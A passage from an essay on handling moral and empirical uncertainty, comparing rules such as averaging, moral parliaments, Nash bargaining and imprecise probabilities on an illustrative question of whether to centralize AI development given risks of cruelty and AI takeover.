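People who are unsure which moral theory is right can average K across theories, but an extreme theory can then dominate the result, which is fanaticism about theories instead of outcomes. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a view on which K is 10 and 1% confident in a view on which it is 100,000. The average K is about 1,010, well above the flip point, so they oppose centralizing despite being 99% confident in a view that supports it. Any confidence above about 0.18% in the extreme view would have the same effect.

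Bostrom (2009) suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A theory gets no extra delegates for assigning higher stakes to a decision. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning. Even a small group of delegates can then bargain with the majority, because its votes would raise the majority's chance of winning.

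Here, the 99 delegates who put K at 10 would gain 0.028 from centralizing, while the one who puts it at 100,000 would lose 16. Suppose adding a safeguard means giving up 0.005 in value but lowers s_h under the merged project from 1% to 0.7%. The majority would then gain 0.025, and the other delegate would gain 5 instead of losing 16. Merging with the safeguard is therefore better than separate projects on both theories, and the majority could offer the safeguard in exchange for the remaining vote.

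*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) models moral uncertainty as a negotiation between moral theories. It uses the Nash solution, which picks the option that maximizes the product of the theories' gains from agreement, with more weight on more probable theories. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million would multiply every option's product by the same factor, so the choice wouldn't change. The result can still depend on whether the theories bargain over one decision at a time or many at once, and on what happens if they fail to agree.

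Bargaining is also not clearly better than averaging. The working-paper version found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively preferred averaging. The published article calls it an open question whether bargaining is better than averaging the theories after putting them on a common scale. If we rescaled the theories so that the two options differed by the same amount under every theory, the view with 99% credence would win, and centralizing would be the better choice.

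The objection to all these methods is that a less probable theory should sometimes guide the choice because more is at stake if it is true. A person who is 90% sure that fish feel nothing may still have good reason not to torture one for a moment's amusement. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor and admitted that it leaves a lot unspecified. A decision rule can still give serious moral risks extra influence without letting one theory's numbers decide everything.

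For some decisions, people can divide their resources instead of voting. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop a bargaining approach that supports splitting donations among the charities that different moral theories recommend. A government could divide a safety budget this way, but it can't merge 1% of the world's AI development to satisfy a theory with 1% credence.

### Probabilities that nobody can pin down

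The rules so far require a single value for each probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to expected utility theory. A person with imprecise probabilities uses a range of values because the evidence doesn't support any single one.

Suppose s_h could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2% and s_a anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%. These ranges are invented, though narrower than the disagreement over s_h would justify. The table shows the gain from centralizing at K = 1,000:

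| | s_a = 0.05% | s_a = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **s_h = 0.2%** | +0.01 | +0.19 |
| **s_h = 2%** | −0.35 | −0.17 |

Some estimates favour centralizing and others oppose it. Pettigrew notes that theories of imprecise probability share the principle that an option is better if every probability in the range makes it better. At K = 10, all four corners favour centralizing, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. At K = 1,000, some favour it and others don't, so the principle permits either choice.

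A more cautious person might choose the option whose worst expected value is least bad. With these ranges, both options do worst when s_h is 2% and s_a is 0.5%, and separate projects do better in that case. Raising the upper limit on s_a to 1% reverses the result. The choice under this rule therefore depends on the ends of the ranges, where the evidence is weakest.

Treating ignorance as equal probability doesn't avoid the problem either. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that we may know so little about the distant future that we should consider good and bad futures equally likely. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political predictions become little better than chance after about five years. Setting s_h and s_a equal by the same reasoning would make centralizing better at every K, because it lowers the total risk of takeover,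 so a complete lack of evidence would produce a firm recommendation. A range describes the uncertainty more honestly, and the evidence that people enjoy or endorse cruelty is a reason not to set s_h and s_a equal.

Some measures can be worthwhile under all the estimates, even when the estimates differ on whether centralizing is. A safeguard that halved s_h under either arrangement, without affecting the other inputs, would be worth at least 0.05 at every point in the ranges when K is 1,000. If its downsides were smaller than that, it would be worth having whether or not a merger went ahead. A measure that lowered s_h but raised s_a or the chance of an AI takeover might not pass this test. A measure that makes a future decision easier to reverse might pass, if delay doesn't add too much risk.

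The objection to requiring all the estimates to agree is that the rule often gives no answer, and almost never gives one when the estimates range widely enough. Someone eventually has to decide whether to merge the projects, and doing nothing is also a choice. The reply is that a rule shouldn't give a confident answer when the evidence doesn't support one. This rule still recommends measures that reduce cruelty under every estimate.

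The table applies each rule to the running example. The last two rows use the invented moral views and ranges described above.

| Rule | Verdict on centralizing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Better below K = 187, worse above it | A tiny chance can decide everything |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 1,000 | Better at every K | The same risk counts once a takeover has happened |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | Same as expected value | Depends on how one divides up the outcomes |
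| Cap K at 100 | Better | Can prefer an option that is worse for everyone |
| Cap K at 1,000 | Worse if K exceeds 187 | The same, and the choice of cap decides |
| Square the probabilities | Better below K = 168, worse above it | Makes extinction preferable at a lower K |
| Stochastic dominance | Either is permitted without background uncertainty; with enough of it, usually the same as expected value | Often gives no verdict |
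| Moral parliament | Better, preferably with a safeguard | May give too little weight to a theory with more at stake |
| Agreement among all estimates | Better at K = 10, either permitted at K = 1,000 | Wide ranges leave most choices open |
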